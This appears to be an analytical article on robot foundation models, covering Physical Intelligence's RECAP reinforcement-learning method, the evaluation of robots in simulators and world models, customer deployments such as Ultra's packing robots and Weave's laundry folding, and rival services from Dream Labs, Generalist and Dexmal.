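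Reinforcement learning also uses the attempts in which nobody stepped in, including the failures. PI introduced its method, RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), with π\*0.6 in November 2025. The main difficulty is working out which action caused a result. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle, it may not get stuck until several seconds later, when it tries to insert the holder.

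RECAP handles this with a value function, a second neural network that estimates how well an attempt is going. PI first trains it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. An attempt loses one point per time step, success adds nothing, and failure subtracts a large penalty. The value V of a situation is the expected total from there to the end, so if the attempt is going to succeed, V is minus the number of steps left. The network has a 670-million-parameter backbone and takes the same kinds of images and instructions as input as the robot model does.

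The advantage of an action compares the situation before it with the situation N steps later:

A = (points over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose that before the robot grasps the filter holder, the value function predicts 3,000 more steps to finish the task. Fifty steps later, after a good grasp, it predicts 2,900. The advantage is 3,000 − 50 − 2,900 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. After a grasp at the wrong angle, the prediction might instead rise to 3,400 steps, for an advantage of −450. The bad grasp receives a negative advantage even though the robot has not yet tried to insert the holder.

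PI turns this number into a text label. The training example includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model trains on both good and bad actions, and when the robot runs, the prompt always specifies a positive advantage. The quality labels in π0.7 work in much the same way, but people assign them, while here PI uses the value function to rate every moment of an attempt.

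For a new task, RECAP then goes through these steps:

1. PI fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, with every action labelled positive.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may correct some of them.
3. PI retrains the value function on everything collected for the task and uses it to label the robot's own actions. Corrections always get a positive label.
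4. PI retrains the robot model with the new labels, and returns to step 2 if needed.

PI starts each round from the general model instead of the previous round's version. It found that this prevents the model from drifting. The peer-reviewed version of *π*0.6* reports that each round takes an average of about 200 hours on an H100 processor, with a range of 20 to 520. The value function is not needed when the robot runs, so it adds no delay.

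### What RECAP achieved

PI tested RECAP on folding t-shirts and shorts, folding more varied laundry, making double espressos and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, the final models had more than twice the throughput of versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and roughly half the failure rate. Success rates were at least 90 percent on every task except varied laundry, which PI scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

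Some tasks took much more practice than others. For t-shirts and shorts, PI collected 300 attempts without corrections on four robots in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90 percent after the first round, and throughput rose by half over the two rounds. For boxes, PI collected 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. With a limit of ten minutes per box, each round's 960 attempts could take up to 160 hours of robot time.

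The strict collar test is closest to the laundry's problem. PI started every attempt with the shirt in a position that often led the earlier model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a particular mistake, provided someone can set up the situation hundreds of times.

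RECAP probably wouldn't teach a robot to turn a shirt the right way out from scratch. It learns from whatever the robot happens to try, and a robot that never gets a sleeve through has no success to learn from. The robot would still need demonstrations first. On t-shirts and shorts, PI found that demonstrations and corrections alone worked less well than the full method, so the robot's own attempts did help.

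### Practising the last few millimetres

In March 2026, PI published *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a faster method for short, precise movements. The method fine-tunes π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations and then freezes it. A small added network compresses the model's internal calculations into a short list of numbers, the RL token. Two other small networks, a critic and an actor, learn from this token while the robot practises. The critic estimates how likely an action chunk is to lead to success, and the actor adjusts the chunk that π0.6 generates.

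Training adjusts the actor to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where Q is the critic's estimate, x is the token together with readings such as joint positions, a is the actor's chunk, ã is π0.6's proposal, and β sets how closely the actor must stick to that proposal. Without the second term, the robot would have to search among far too many movements, and performance dropped more than when the team removed any other part.

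The team applied this only to the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a network cable, and plugging in a charger. π0.6 did the rest of each task. After 400 to 1,000 practice attempts, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, the robot did the hard part up to three times as fast. Success on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 percent, a gain large enough to detect in a few dozen test attempts.

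On the network cable task, reinforcement learning was also compared with DAgger. The two methods succeeded about equally often, but the robot was much slower with DAgger, because DAgger imitates people. Half of the attempts after reinforcement learning were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press and wiggle the plug when it didn't go in at once, which no operator had shown it. A person still had to judge every attempt and, during training, decide when the small networks should take over.

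### What the Pi API is known to offer

In its description of the service, Physical Intelligence mentions neither reinforcement learning nor a tool for live corrections.

| Use of failures | What it requires | Known position in the Pi API |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | New recordings of the difficult case | Offered |
| DAgger | A way for a person to take over during a task | Not mentioned, but customers could probably upload corrections as demonstrations |
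| RECAP | Hundreds of attempts marked as success or failure, and a value function | Not mentioned |
| RL token | Access to the model's internal calculations, and training while the robot works | Not mentioned |

A new task has no RECAP specialist to copy, so the documented service relies on imitation. A customer who wants a robot to work faster than its operators may therefore need help that the public description doesn't include.

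### Testing without a robot

Real tests take so long that many researchers want to run most of them on a computer. According to *X2Real* (2026), tests on a real robot include real sensor noise, contact and delays, but laboratories have few robots, and their different set-ups make results hard to reproduce. RoboArena, a public benchmark, partly solves this by spreading real tests of the same models across many places. Researchers now also use its leaderboard to check simulators.

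Conventional simulators calculate the physics of a scene that someone has built. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with 752 real RoboArena attempts at picking up objects and found a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real attempts. *PolaRiS* (2025) builds simulations from real scenes and also reports a strong correlation, based on 20 real attempts per model in each of six environments.

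A newer approach uses a world model, a video generator that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action. The robot model chooses its next actions from the generated images, and the cycle repeats without a real robot. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight models this way in *RoboWorld*, starting from the first images of real RoboArena episodes. They generated 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each, and GPT-4o scored the robot's progress. The scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989. The test took 100 hours on an H100, whereas real robots would have needed about 35 hours of movement, plus people to reset every scene.

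Other teams report similar figures. Runway reports 0.95 for its own world model, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six models, but it gave the world model each complete sequence of actions in advance, so the robot models never had to react to a generated image.

These correlations are less useful to a customer than they sound, because a simulator can correlate perfectly with reality and still overestimate success rates. If it gave scores of 30, 60 and 90 percent to models that actually succeed 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time, the correlation would be 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reported slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality for models including π0 and π0.5. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success.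 Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator, but that is still too large an error to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from 95 percent.

World models are also poor at showing why a robot fails, and PI's cycle depends on knowing that. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared failures in seven world models with failures in conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot picked up a cloth and dropped it, while the world model showed it reaching for the basket. A developer who trusted the video would record demonstrations of choosing the right object, when the robot needed a better grip.

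On the simulated two-armed tasks, the world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The team also made small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that lowered the success rate. The world models underestimated the drop in 95 percent of these cases, so they would tend to miss the conditions in which a robot stops working.

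For now, a laundry could use simulation to discard clearly bad checkpoints, if it had a simulator that handled its robot and cloth well. It would still need to test on real shirts to find out what to record next. Jeon and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, which excludes PI's newest models, π0.6 and π0.7. A researcher with API access could in principle connect a simulator to the gateway in place of a robot, but PI doesn't say whether it would allow this.

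## What partners and early users did with the models

PI's announcement features 19 companies. PI built robot systems with Actor, AgRobotics, CloudChef, Ultra, Weave and an unnamed dairy partner. Fourteen companies, again including Ultra, used early access to the API to improve their robots on their own: Almond, Argon Robotics, Chef Robotics, Deft, Dream Machines, Formic, Foundry, Frontier Machines, General Instinct, Intuition.dev, Omakase, robot.com, Ultra and Yondu.

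Some of the companies with early access already had closer ties to PI, so their experience may not show what a developer from the waitlist can expect. Ultra is one of them, and the hackathon in the early-access gallery carries Actor's logo. By June 2026 robot.com was developing a custom model with PI, according to 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026) ("US delivery-robot start-up teams up with Physical Intelligence to enter humanoids"), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Among the other companies, Almond's case is the best documented.

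### Almond's four days

Almond builds Axol, a two-armed robot for other developers, and wants it to eventually build itself. In PI's video, which plays at normal speed, Axol deburrs spacers for its own assembly, removing the rough edges left by cutting. Almond got the model after four days of work with the API.

Four days is quick. The hardest π0 tasks needed 100 hours of demonstrations, which is more than a single robot could record in that time, even before training and testing. However, PI does not say whether Almond already had recordings when the four days began.

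Almond also had earlier experience with robots. Its launch statement, *Axol*, describes a year of putting other makers' robots into factories and grocery stores, where the robots kept breaking, cables failed, and recording data was too difficult. Almond designed the Axol robot to avoid these problems and supplies it with software for collecting data. It therefore came to the API with a robot it knew thoroughly, a working way to record demonstrations, and a task from its own workshop. A company with a newly bought robot and no recording software would probably take longer.

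The robot is cheap by industrial standards. In *Almond Wants to Put Their Dual-Arm Axol Robot on Your Assembly Line*, Coward gives a price of $7,999, or $11,999 with a base, three cameras and a computer. He found the specifications compelling but thought the aluminium, steel tube and 3D-printed plastic made it feel home-made. If such a robot can do useful factory work, that supports PI's view that the model matters more than expensive hardware. But PI doesn't report how many spacers Axol finished or how many passed inspection. It took four days to get a demonstration working, and making the process dependable enough for production could take much longer.

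### Actor's wheel loader

The most unusual machine in PI's announcement is a driverless wheel loader in Utah. PI filmed it filling a dump truck at a commercial site and shows the video at double speed.

It is also the best evidence that PI's models can adapt to machines very different from a two-armed robot. A bucket that enters the pile slightly to one side still fills, so the job is more forgiving than folding in that respect, but a mistake beside the truck could do far more damage than a mistake in folding.

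An empty cab doesn't prove that the machine works alone. Someone may be watching from the edge of the site or waiting to take over by remote control. Physical Intelligence doesn't address this in its caption, or give the number of trucks loaded, hours worked or human takeovers. Viewers can play the video at half speed to judge the pace, but they can't tell how many attempts came before it or what happened afterwards.

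Other driverless machines already do similar work. The Robot Report described in August 2026 how Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, had put excavators without operators on infrastructure projects in Texas and Nevada. The construction magazine ENR reported that Bedrock's excavators had removed 65,000 cubic yards of dirt on one project. A contractor who also knows the number of machines and working days can compare that total with a human crew's, but PI's video doesn't allow that comparison. Actor's loader is new in that its model comes from the same company and general approach as the models that fold laundry.

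### Weave's laundry robots

Weave folds laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area and is developing robots for homes. In February 2026, PI published Weave's account of using π0.6 at a San Francisco laundromat. The robots there fold t-shirts, long-sleeved shirts, shorts and pants in many sizes and fabrics, and remote specialists correct folds when needed.

Physical Intelligence shows most of the results as charts without printed values. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes to PI co-founder Sergey Levine the figure that the laundry robot ran autonomously 92 percent of the time. For the gains from adding Weave's recordings to π0.6's original training, the chart scales set upper limits on the counts. The intervention chart stops at 20 per full load, so at most ten interventions remained after the number was halved.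 The missed-grasp chart, which counts runs of at least two misses in a row, stops at 35, so at most about 20 remained after the 42 percent drop.

According to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, Weave's first home robot, Isaac 0, takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, and a remote specialist typically takes over for five to ten seconds at a time. If the 92 percent applied to a 30-minute load, a person would control the robot for about two and a half minutes, or roughly seven seconds for each of the 20 interventions, which is within that range. For a 90-minute load, each intervention would have to last more than 20 seconds. The figures may come from different robots and models, so this is only a rough check.

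The measure can mislead because a slow robot scores higher than a fast one that needs the same amount of help. A robot that needs two minutes of help with a load is 90 percent autonomous if the load takes 20 minutes and 95 percent autonomous if it takes 40. Weave reports that folding became faster with PI's models, so slowness probably doesn't explain its improvement, but comparing two companies' percentages would require knowing how long each takes per load.

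The autonomy figure also depends on the mix of laundry. Weave told customers that Isaac 0 could fold t-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needed help with pants, underwear and pillowcases, so a laundromat could raise its figure by giving the robot a larger share of t-shirts.

Weave still relied on people several months later. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes its next home robot, which moves around on wheels, puts clothes away and makes beds. It costs $7,999 or $449 a month, about the same as Isaac 0, and a person can still take over remotely for difficult tasks. Buyers may not mind this if the laundry gets folded and they are comfortable with a stranger occasionally seeing through the cameras, but Weave has to pay for the help out of the monthly fee.

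### Ultra's packing robots

Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. A human worker doing this job puts items in a box, seals it and labels it, according to Y Combinator's *Ultra*. The work is hard to automate with fixed motions because the items, soft packaging and other machinery vary. Ultra's current robot, the OP1, is stationary and has two arms with grippers shaped like forklift prongs.

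Ultra's results with π0.6 are the strongest that PI has published from a customer's site. PI shows an uncut video of a full shift in which the robot worked at 96.4 percent autonomy. This is much better evidence than a short clip because no failures during the shift are cut out, although PI and Ultra could still choose which shift to show. RoboHorizon reports a speed of 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

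PI does not say how long the shift lasted or how Ultra calculated autonomy. If the shift lasted eight hours and the robot worked autonomously for 96.4 percent of that time, a person would have controlled it for about 17 minutes. If the figure instead refers to items, the robot would have needed help with about 48 of the 1,320 it packed, or six an hour over the same eight hours.

By one rival's standard, Ultra's robots need help too often. Wulfmeier, a former DeepMind researcher now at the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, told Fortune (2026) that 80 percent performance is basically useless in a real warehouse, and that robots often stop making economic sense if a person has to step in even once an hour. He is probably right when somebody has to walk across the building to free a stuck robot, but Ultra's staff help remotely. If each robot needs help 3.6 percent of the time, one person could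 in theory look after 27 robots. The real number would be lower, because several robots may need help at once, but even ten per person could make the work affordable.

Packing also became faster when PI included Ultra's recordings in π0.6's original training. The chart comparing the success rates of π0.5 and π0.6 runs only from 85 to 100 percent, so both models were presumably in that range. At 165 items an hour, moving from 90 to 95 percent would still prevent about eight failures every hour. Ultra also found that π0.6 behaved better in unusual situations, where it used a wider range of ways to recover and stuck to the one it started. The model followed prompts more closely too, so Ultra could divide a job into smaller steps and adapt the robot to more customers' routines.

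Ultra had packed more than 500,000 orders by October 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026). A single robot packing 165 items an hour, with one item per order, would need about 3,000 hours to do that. The total is good evidence that warehouses keep using the robots, but it covers an unknown mix of models and includes orders that people helped with. Ultra had raised $62 million by then, according to both Nexithon Technologies and Deutscher's *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M* (2026).

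Older warehouse robots have a much longer record. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. Unloading boxes is a narrower job than packing assorted products, so the totals don't show which robot is better. But at Stretch's pace, a problem that affects one box in 100,000 would occur about eight times a week, while Ultra would have had it only about five times so far.

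### robot.com and Formic

Two of the early API users already had businesses built around robots. robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, is known for delivering food on university campuses. Its new R-noid, a humanoid on wheels, packs orders, loads boxes and tidies counters. By June 2026 the company had placed nearly 40 of them with about a dozen customers. At the Harbor Links golf course in New York, an R-noid loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders. PI's custom model was still in development at that point, so these deployments aren't evidence of how well it works.

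Formic, which rents robots to factories, raised $50 million in October. Its chief executive, Saman Farid, called a capable robot and a productive one "two very different challenges" (Dina, 2026, *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*). The difference matters to a rental company because a factory can presumably return a robot that does too little work.

### How strong the evidence is

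The table gathers the published figures for the four best-documented cases.

| | Actor | Almond | Weave | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI's role | Built the system with Actor | Provided the API | Built the system with Weave | Both |
| Longest run described | None given | None given | Full laundry loads | One full shift |
| Speed | None given | None given | 30–90 minutes a load for Isaac 0 | 165 items an hour |
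| Human help | Nobody in the cab; remote help not addressed | None given | 8% of the time | 3.6%, with the measure undefined |
| Success rate | None given | None given | None given | Chart from 85 to 100% |

The useful numbers all come from Weave and Ultra, which worked closely with PI, used π0.6, and contributed recordings to that model's original training. There are almost no numbers for the cases closest to an ordinary API customer's situation. Ultra's 96.4 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a new developer will get, although newer models may narrow the gap.

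PI also chose what to show, and it does not say how many companies had early access, how many gave up, or how many attempts preceded each video. Ten successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The companies also have reasons to be positive, since most sell robots and many are raising money. Weave and Ultra have paying customers, but PI reportedly had no revenue in late October, so those customers' fees may not yet have had to cover a commercial price for the model.

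A video is still enough to show that something is possible. PI's models have controlled a wheel loader, a cheap two-armed workbench robot, laundry-folding robots and warehouse-packing robots. That range would be hard to explain if the models worked only on PI's own machines. Almond's four days show that an experienced team can get a new task running within a week. Ultra's uncut video of a shift makes it fairly clear that a fine-tuned model can do hours of commercial work with occasional help.

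A customer could easily collect the figures needed to judge whether the robots are reliable enough to be worth buying. Ultra or Weave could choose a month in advance and publish the results from every robot, including shifts when someone switched a robot off. The most useful figures would be completed jobs per hour, minutes of human help per hour, and errors that customers found later, such as a wrong item in a sealed box. Actor would also need to report emergency stops, spills and collisions, along with the time a human operator takes to fill the same truck. Almond could start by counting good spacers per hour, which would be more useful if the company repeated the count after a few weeks of wear on the tools.

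Comparisons with other models would also help. 钛媒体 points out that companies used to show their models only in their own demonstrations, but robot makers with API access can now compare them directly. Published results from a robot maker that PI did not select, including failures as well as successes, would be better evidence than more videos.

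## Rival APIs and open models

Robot makers could also get models from PI's rivals in late 2026, and some of their services predated the Pi API. In a June 2026 profile of Generalist, another robot model company, Sacra described Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics as already available through an API. According to Li, the Chinese company Dexmal launched its cloud service on 9 July, three months before PI. Dream Labs, a start-up founded by former NVIDIA researchers, opened its service on 19 October, six days after PI's announcement.

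Dream Labs nevertheless calls its service the first publicly available API for a robot foundation model, as Koetsier reports in *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (2026). The claim is fair in comparison with PI, which makes developers apply for access, but it is true overall only if Google and Dexmal also restricted access.

### Dream Labs and world action models

Dream Labs offers Dream-1, a world action model. This kind of model predicts video of how the scene will change and generates movements to match, whereas a VLA such as π0 outputs only movements. To fold a t-shirt, it would predict images of the sleeve coming up and over, along with the gripper movements that make this happen. π0.7 does something similar when it follows subgoal images, but it gets them from a separate model and only every few seconds.

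The model is meant to learn from video how objects move and respond, as 吕 explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (2026) ("Former NVIDIA team opens a crack in robotics' chicken-and-egg problem"). It does this by predicting the next images, so it needs the robot recordings mainly to learn which movements produce which changes.

The team introduced this approach in February 2026 with a model called DreamZero. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the researchers trained DreamZero further on 30 minutes of recordings from a robot called YAM, and it could then use that robot for tasks it had never seen. Dream Labs says Dream-1 needs no recordings from a new robot if the robot has two arms with parallel grippers, whose fingers open and close like a clamp.

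Dream-1 can switch robots partly because of what it outputs. According to 吕, it specifies where each gripper should go and how far it should open, instead of an angle for every joint. Software on the robot's side then has to work out the joint angles. Two arms with different joints can put their grippers in the same place, so the same output can work for both.

Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it might send the gripper to a spot that the arm can reach only by knocking its elbow into a shelf, or can't reach at all. Possible causes of failure include obstacles, joint limits and unusual arm geometry. Dream-1 also doesn't handle walking or driving, hands with several fingers, or control of a whole body. It covers a much narrower range of machines than PI, whose partners include the maker of a driverless wheel loader. But a customer with the right kind of robot can start without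 recording any data.

Twelve outside groups tried Dream-1 before the launch, including Hugging Face in Paris and the Korean university KAIST. Dream Labs' videos, played at eight times normal speed, show these groups' robots picking up a cube, pulling out a tissue and stacking cups. In its own laboratory, Dream Labs had robots fold a shirt and put an egg into the empty slot of a carton. Other clips show Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation, with up to five selected attempts for each. These clips are good evidence that one model can control many different robots, but they don't show how often it fails or how useful it is at normal speed.

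Y Combinator describes Robocurve, one of the twelve testers, as a public benefit corporation that measures how well robots and AI models do real-world tasks. Its clip shows a robot standing three bottles upright. An evaluator like Robocurve could provide the independent success rates that most robot models lack, but a single clip doesn't provide a success rate.

The available figures come from Dream Labs. 吕 reports that in the company's own evaluation, Dream-1 scored an average of 59 percent per task and cost about a sixteenth as much per attempt as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the score gives credit for partly finished tasks, the success rate is lower. Koetsier gives 80 percent for simple pick-and-place jobs. 吕 warns that benchmark scores don't predict success in a factory or home, much less show that the robot can work unsupervised.

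Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour, according to its own announcement, though Koetsier reports a price as low as 75 cents. If a robot tries to pick up and put down two objects a minute and succeeds 80 percent of the time, it would succeed 96 times and fail 24 times in an hour. At $3 an hour, the model would cost about 3 cents per success. If each failure takes a person a minute to fix, the 24 minutes of labor would cost $8 at a wage of $20 an hour. Improving the success rate would therefore save this customer more than a lower hourly price.

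According to Koetsier, customers who need better results can send demonstrations to Dream Labs and receive a custom model within hours. Li points out that in Dream Labs' simulated tests, fine-tuning made most, but not all, robots better at following instructions. A Dream Labs customer with a difficult task may end up recording demonstrations just as a PI customer does, but can first find out, for a few dollars, what the robot can do without them.

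### Generalist and recordings of human hands

Generalist, a company in San Mateo, California, gets around the shortage of robot data by recording people. It trained GEN-1, announced on 2 April 2026, on more than half a million hours of physical work, recorded with cheap devices that people wear. The original training used no robot data. PI recorded about a fiftieth as many hours of demonstrations for π0.

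The devices resemble robot grippers with cameras, and people use them to do ordinary jobs in homes, warehouses and factories, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* ("GEN-1.5 brings important progress"), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The recordings therefore contain the gripper's movements, which ordinary web video lacks. They are also cheaper to make than remote-control demonstrations, because each additional person needs only a recording device, not another robot.

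Rivals can't easily match Generalist's data, though. 丁琰 (Ding Yan), a co-chief technology officer at the Chinese robotics company 鹿明 (Luming), estimated that collecting the 270,000 hours of data Generalist had by November 2025 would take about 1,000 people more than half a year. Building the collection devices would take another four to six months.

Generalist also relies much less than PI on models trained on the web. 极客公园 reports that about 99 percent of GEN-1's parameters were trained from scratch, whereas PI starts from an existing vision-language model. Generalist believes that a robot model needs less pretraining on text and images if it has enough recordings of physical work.

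To use GEN-1 for a task, the company fine-tunes it on about an hour of robot data, which has to teach the model both the robot and the task. Generalist compared the result with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no original training:

| Task | No original training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
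| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 64 to 99 percent, which Generalist presents as its main result, thus appears to be based on three tasks. It is still a large improvement, and Generalist supports it with long runs without human help. Robots packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which makes a failure rate above 0.2 percent unlikely. They also folded 86 t-shirts in a row, but that run is too short to rule out a failure rate as high as 3.4 percent. At that rate, a laundry that folds 500 shirts a day would have 17 failures a day.

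GEN-1 was also fast, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for π0 on an identical box, counting only the time spent folding. Generalist used reinforcement learning to increase the speed, so the comparison reflects more than the quality of the original training. The company says that some tasks it tried did not reach a 99 percent success rate, and that some jobs would need an even higher rate.

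### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist presented GEN-1.5, which can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, someone records the task with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recorded images and movements go into the model's 30-second memory. New images from the robot fill the rest. GEN-1.5 then continues from what is in its memory, much as a language model continues a pattern after one example in its prompt. Its weights don't change, so the new task requires no training run.

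Generalist tried this on ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and pulling money out of a wallet. The robot succeeded 59 percent of the time on average. Ten training steps on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83 percent. By comparison, openpi's worked example uses 20,000 steps. If the method also works for useful jobs, staff could try an idea, see how the robot fails and change the demonstration within minutes, whereas each round with the Pi API requires a fine-tuning run.

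The robot can also combine demonstrations. Generalist gave the robot one recording of opening a pencil pouch and another of taking money out. It did both in sequence and produced the movements in between, which neither recording contained. Simulated demonstrations also worked for some tasks, although the original training included no simulated data.

A 45-second demonstration of folding a shirt would not fit in the 30-second memory, and even a shorter one would leave little room for what the robot has just seen. Generalist also says that skills learned from one demonstration break down more easily than fine-tuned ones.

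Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, was cautiously optimistic, according to 极客公园. He said success may depend on how closely a new task resembles the original training. If that training included people opening thousands of jars, a few seconds may be enough for the model to select the right skill. An unfamiliar machine part would be much harder. NVIDIA has invested in Generalist, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026), and also develops competing models, so Fan has reasons to judge Generalist either favorably or harshly.

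Few companies could check these results themselves. When Generalist announced GEN-1, it gave access to early partners and asked anyone else interested to send an email. Its announcement of GEN-1.5 mentions neither an API nor a price.

### Dexmal

Dexmal's service is the closest to PI's. From its launch in July, customers could run Dexmal's model in the cloud, train it on their own data and have the company host the result. According to Li, the base model, DM0.5, can grasp, push, place and stack objects without extra training. It can tell objects apart by colour, shape and size, and follow a series of instructions. Customers can therefore try it before recording any training data, as with Dream-1.

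On 3 November, Dexmal added more ways to learn from failures. Customers can upload ordinary demonstrations, corrections made while the robot was working, or records of failed attempts, which the service uses for RECAP, PI's reinforcement-learning method. Because PI publishes its methods in detail, Dexmal, a Chinese rival, can publicly offer a PI technique that PI itself may not yet provide to API customers.

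Dexmal reports that robots using its service put more than 1,200 parcels an hour onto a conveyor line, with an overall success rate above 99 percent. At 1,200 parcels an hour, that means up to 12 failures an hour. The robots do a simpler job than Ultra's packing robots, so the speeds aren't comparable. Dexmal also reports a 100 percent success rate on single actions in some real workplaces. Li cautions that this result applies to particular robots and conditions and that a new site may need more training.

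These are the company's own figures, in an article that strongly favours it. But Dexmal also reached the top of the leaderboard for RoboDojo, a shared benchmark with simulated and real tasks, as 雷峰网 reported on 31 August in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* ("No all-round excellence, no million hours for robot models"). This makes DM0.5 more likely to be a serious competitor, though a customer would still want to know how well it learns a new task.

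### Google, NVIDIA and Skild AI

Google's main advantage over the start-ups is its existing cloud business. Sacra argues that Google can distribute Gemini Robotics through its cloud channels without winning a contract for each robot project. A company that already uses Google's servers could easily add a robot model, though it would still have to do the recording and testing itself. Google also makes general-purpose models that can control robots, and two language models now rank above every dedicated robot model in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

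NVIDIA gives robot developers models, along with designs and tools that encourage them to use its processors. Its GR00T models are mainly for humanoid robots. Sacra reports that GR00T N2 led general robot benchmarks in June, and that NVIDIA had released an open design for a humanoid that combines the body, the computer and the software. A company that uses this design gets a model and a robot that already work together. PI's customers have to make the model work with their robot themselves, but they can choose almost any robot.

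Skild AI, an American start-up, trains robots heavily in simulation. According to *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (Humanoids Daily, 2026), its S1 model learned soccer from drills based on human movement, and then from more than 140 years of simulated games against itself. The model then played with real robots. Simulation suits this practice because a computer can run many games at once and falls don't damage robots. It is less clear how much simulation would help with a crumpled shirt, which is harder to simulate than a ball. Skild presented the work as a research result rather than a service that customers can sign up and pay for.

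### Models to download

Companies that want to run a model on their own computers can use the open weights in PI's openpi or one of NVIDIA's GR00T models. The Chinese start-up Spirit has also published an open-source VLA. In June 2026 it was competing for first place on RoboArena, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, but RoboArena marked its ranking as uncertain because it had few test results.

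Downloading a model is free, but the computers to run it may not be. A leaderboard published by NVIDIA gives the success rate of each model in 1,200 attempts, ten for each task, and the graphics memory it needs. These are some of the results from June 2026:

| Model | Type | Success rate | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | World action model | 25.7% | Two processors with 80 GB each |
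| Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | World action model | 22.9% | 9.2 GB |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% | Over 8 GB |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 24 GB |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | Over 8 GB |

Both world action models did better than these three VLAs, which somewhat supports Dream Labs' approach. But π0 dates from 2024, and eleven other models ranked above DreamZero, so this doesn't show that world action models are better in general. The low success rates also show that a downloaded model is mostly a starting point for fine-tuning.

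Memory requirements affect the choice between downloading a model and renting one. A customer could run Cosmos3-Edge-Policy on a consumer graphics card, but DreamZero needs two data-centre processors. For a robot that works only a few hours a week, renting Dream-1 at $3 an hour could easily be cheaper than buying such hardware. A robot that works around the clock would cost about $26,000 a year at the same rate, so its owner has more reason to consider a small open model.

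Runway announced another world action model, Praxis-1, in September 2026. It promised to release the weights "in the coming months", but at first gave access only to selected partners. One of them is Ultra, which works closely with PI but evidently has not committed to PI alone.

Runway has published one test of its view that web video can replace much of the robot data used for training. After fine-tuning, a model trained on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 centimetres, compared with 16.0 for a model trained on video of remotely controlled robots. This is encouraging because web video is far easier to get. But both models needed fine-tuning, so the test does not show that developers can do without demonstrations. An average error of 16 centimetres is also too large for stacking shirts neatly.

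### Choosing an offer

The laundry from the earlier examples should probably start with a model it can try without recording demonstrations. If it has a suitable robot, an afternoon with Dream-1 would cost around $12 and show whether the robot can at least grasp a sleeve. If the folds are poor, the laundry can record demonstrations and compare fine-tuned models from several providers. openpi and Dexmal both use the LeRobot format, so the same recordings should work for both.

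A factory that can't send images outside the building would have to start with open weights or negotiate a local installation. A company with an unusual machine can't use Dream-1 and may need to work directly with a model maker, as Actor did with PI on the wheel loader.

The table compares the main offers. A dash marks a detail that is unclear or unpublished.

| Offer | What the customer gets | Data from the customer's robot | Where the model runs | Price | Access |
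|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi API | Fine-tuning and a hosted model | Demonstrations; minimum not published | PI's cloud | — | Waitlist since 13 October 2026 |
| Dream-1 | Ready-to-use model for two-armed robots with parallel grippers; optional fine-tuning | None to start | Dream Labs' cloud | From $3 an hour | Open to everyone since 19 October 2026 |
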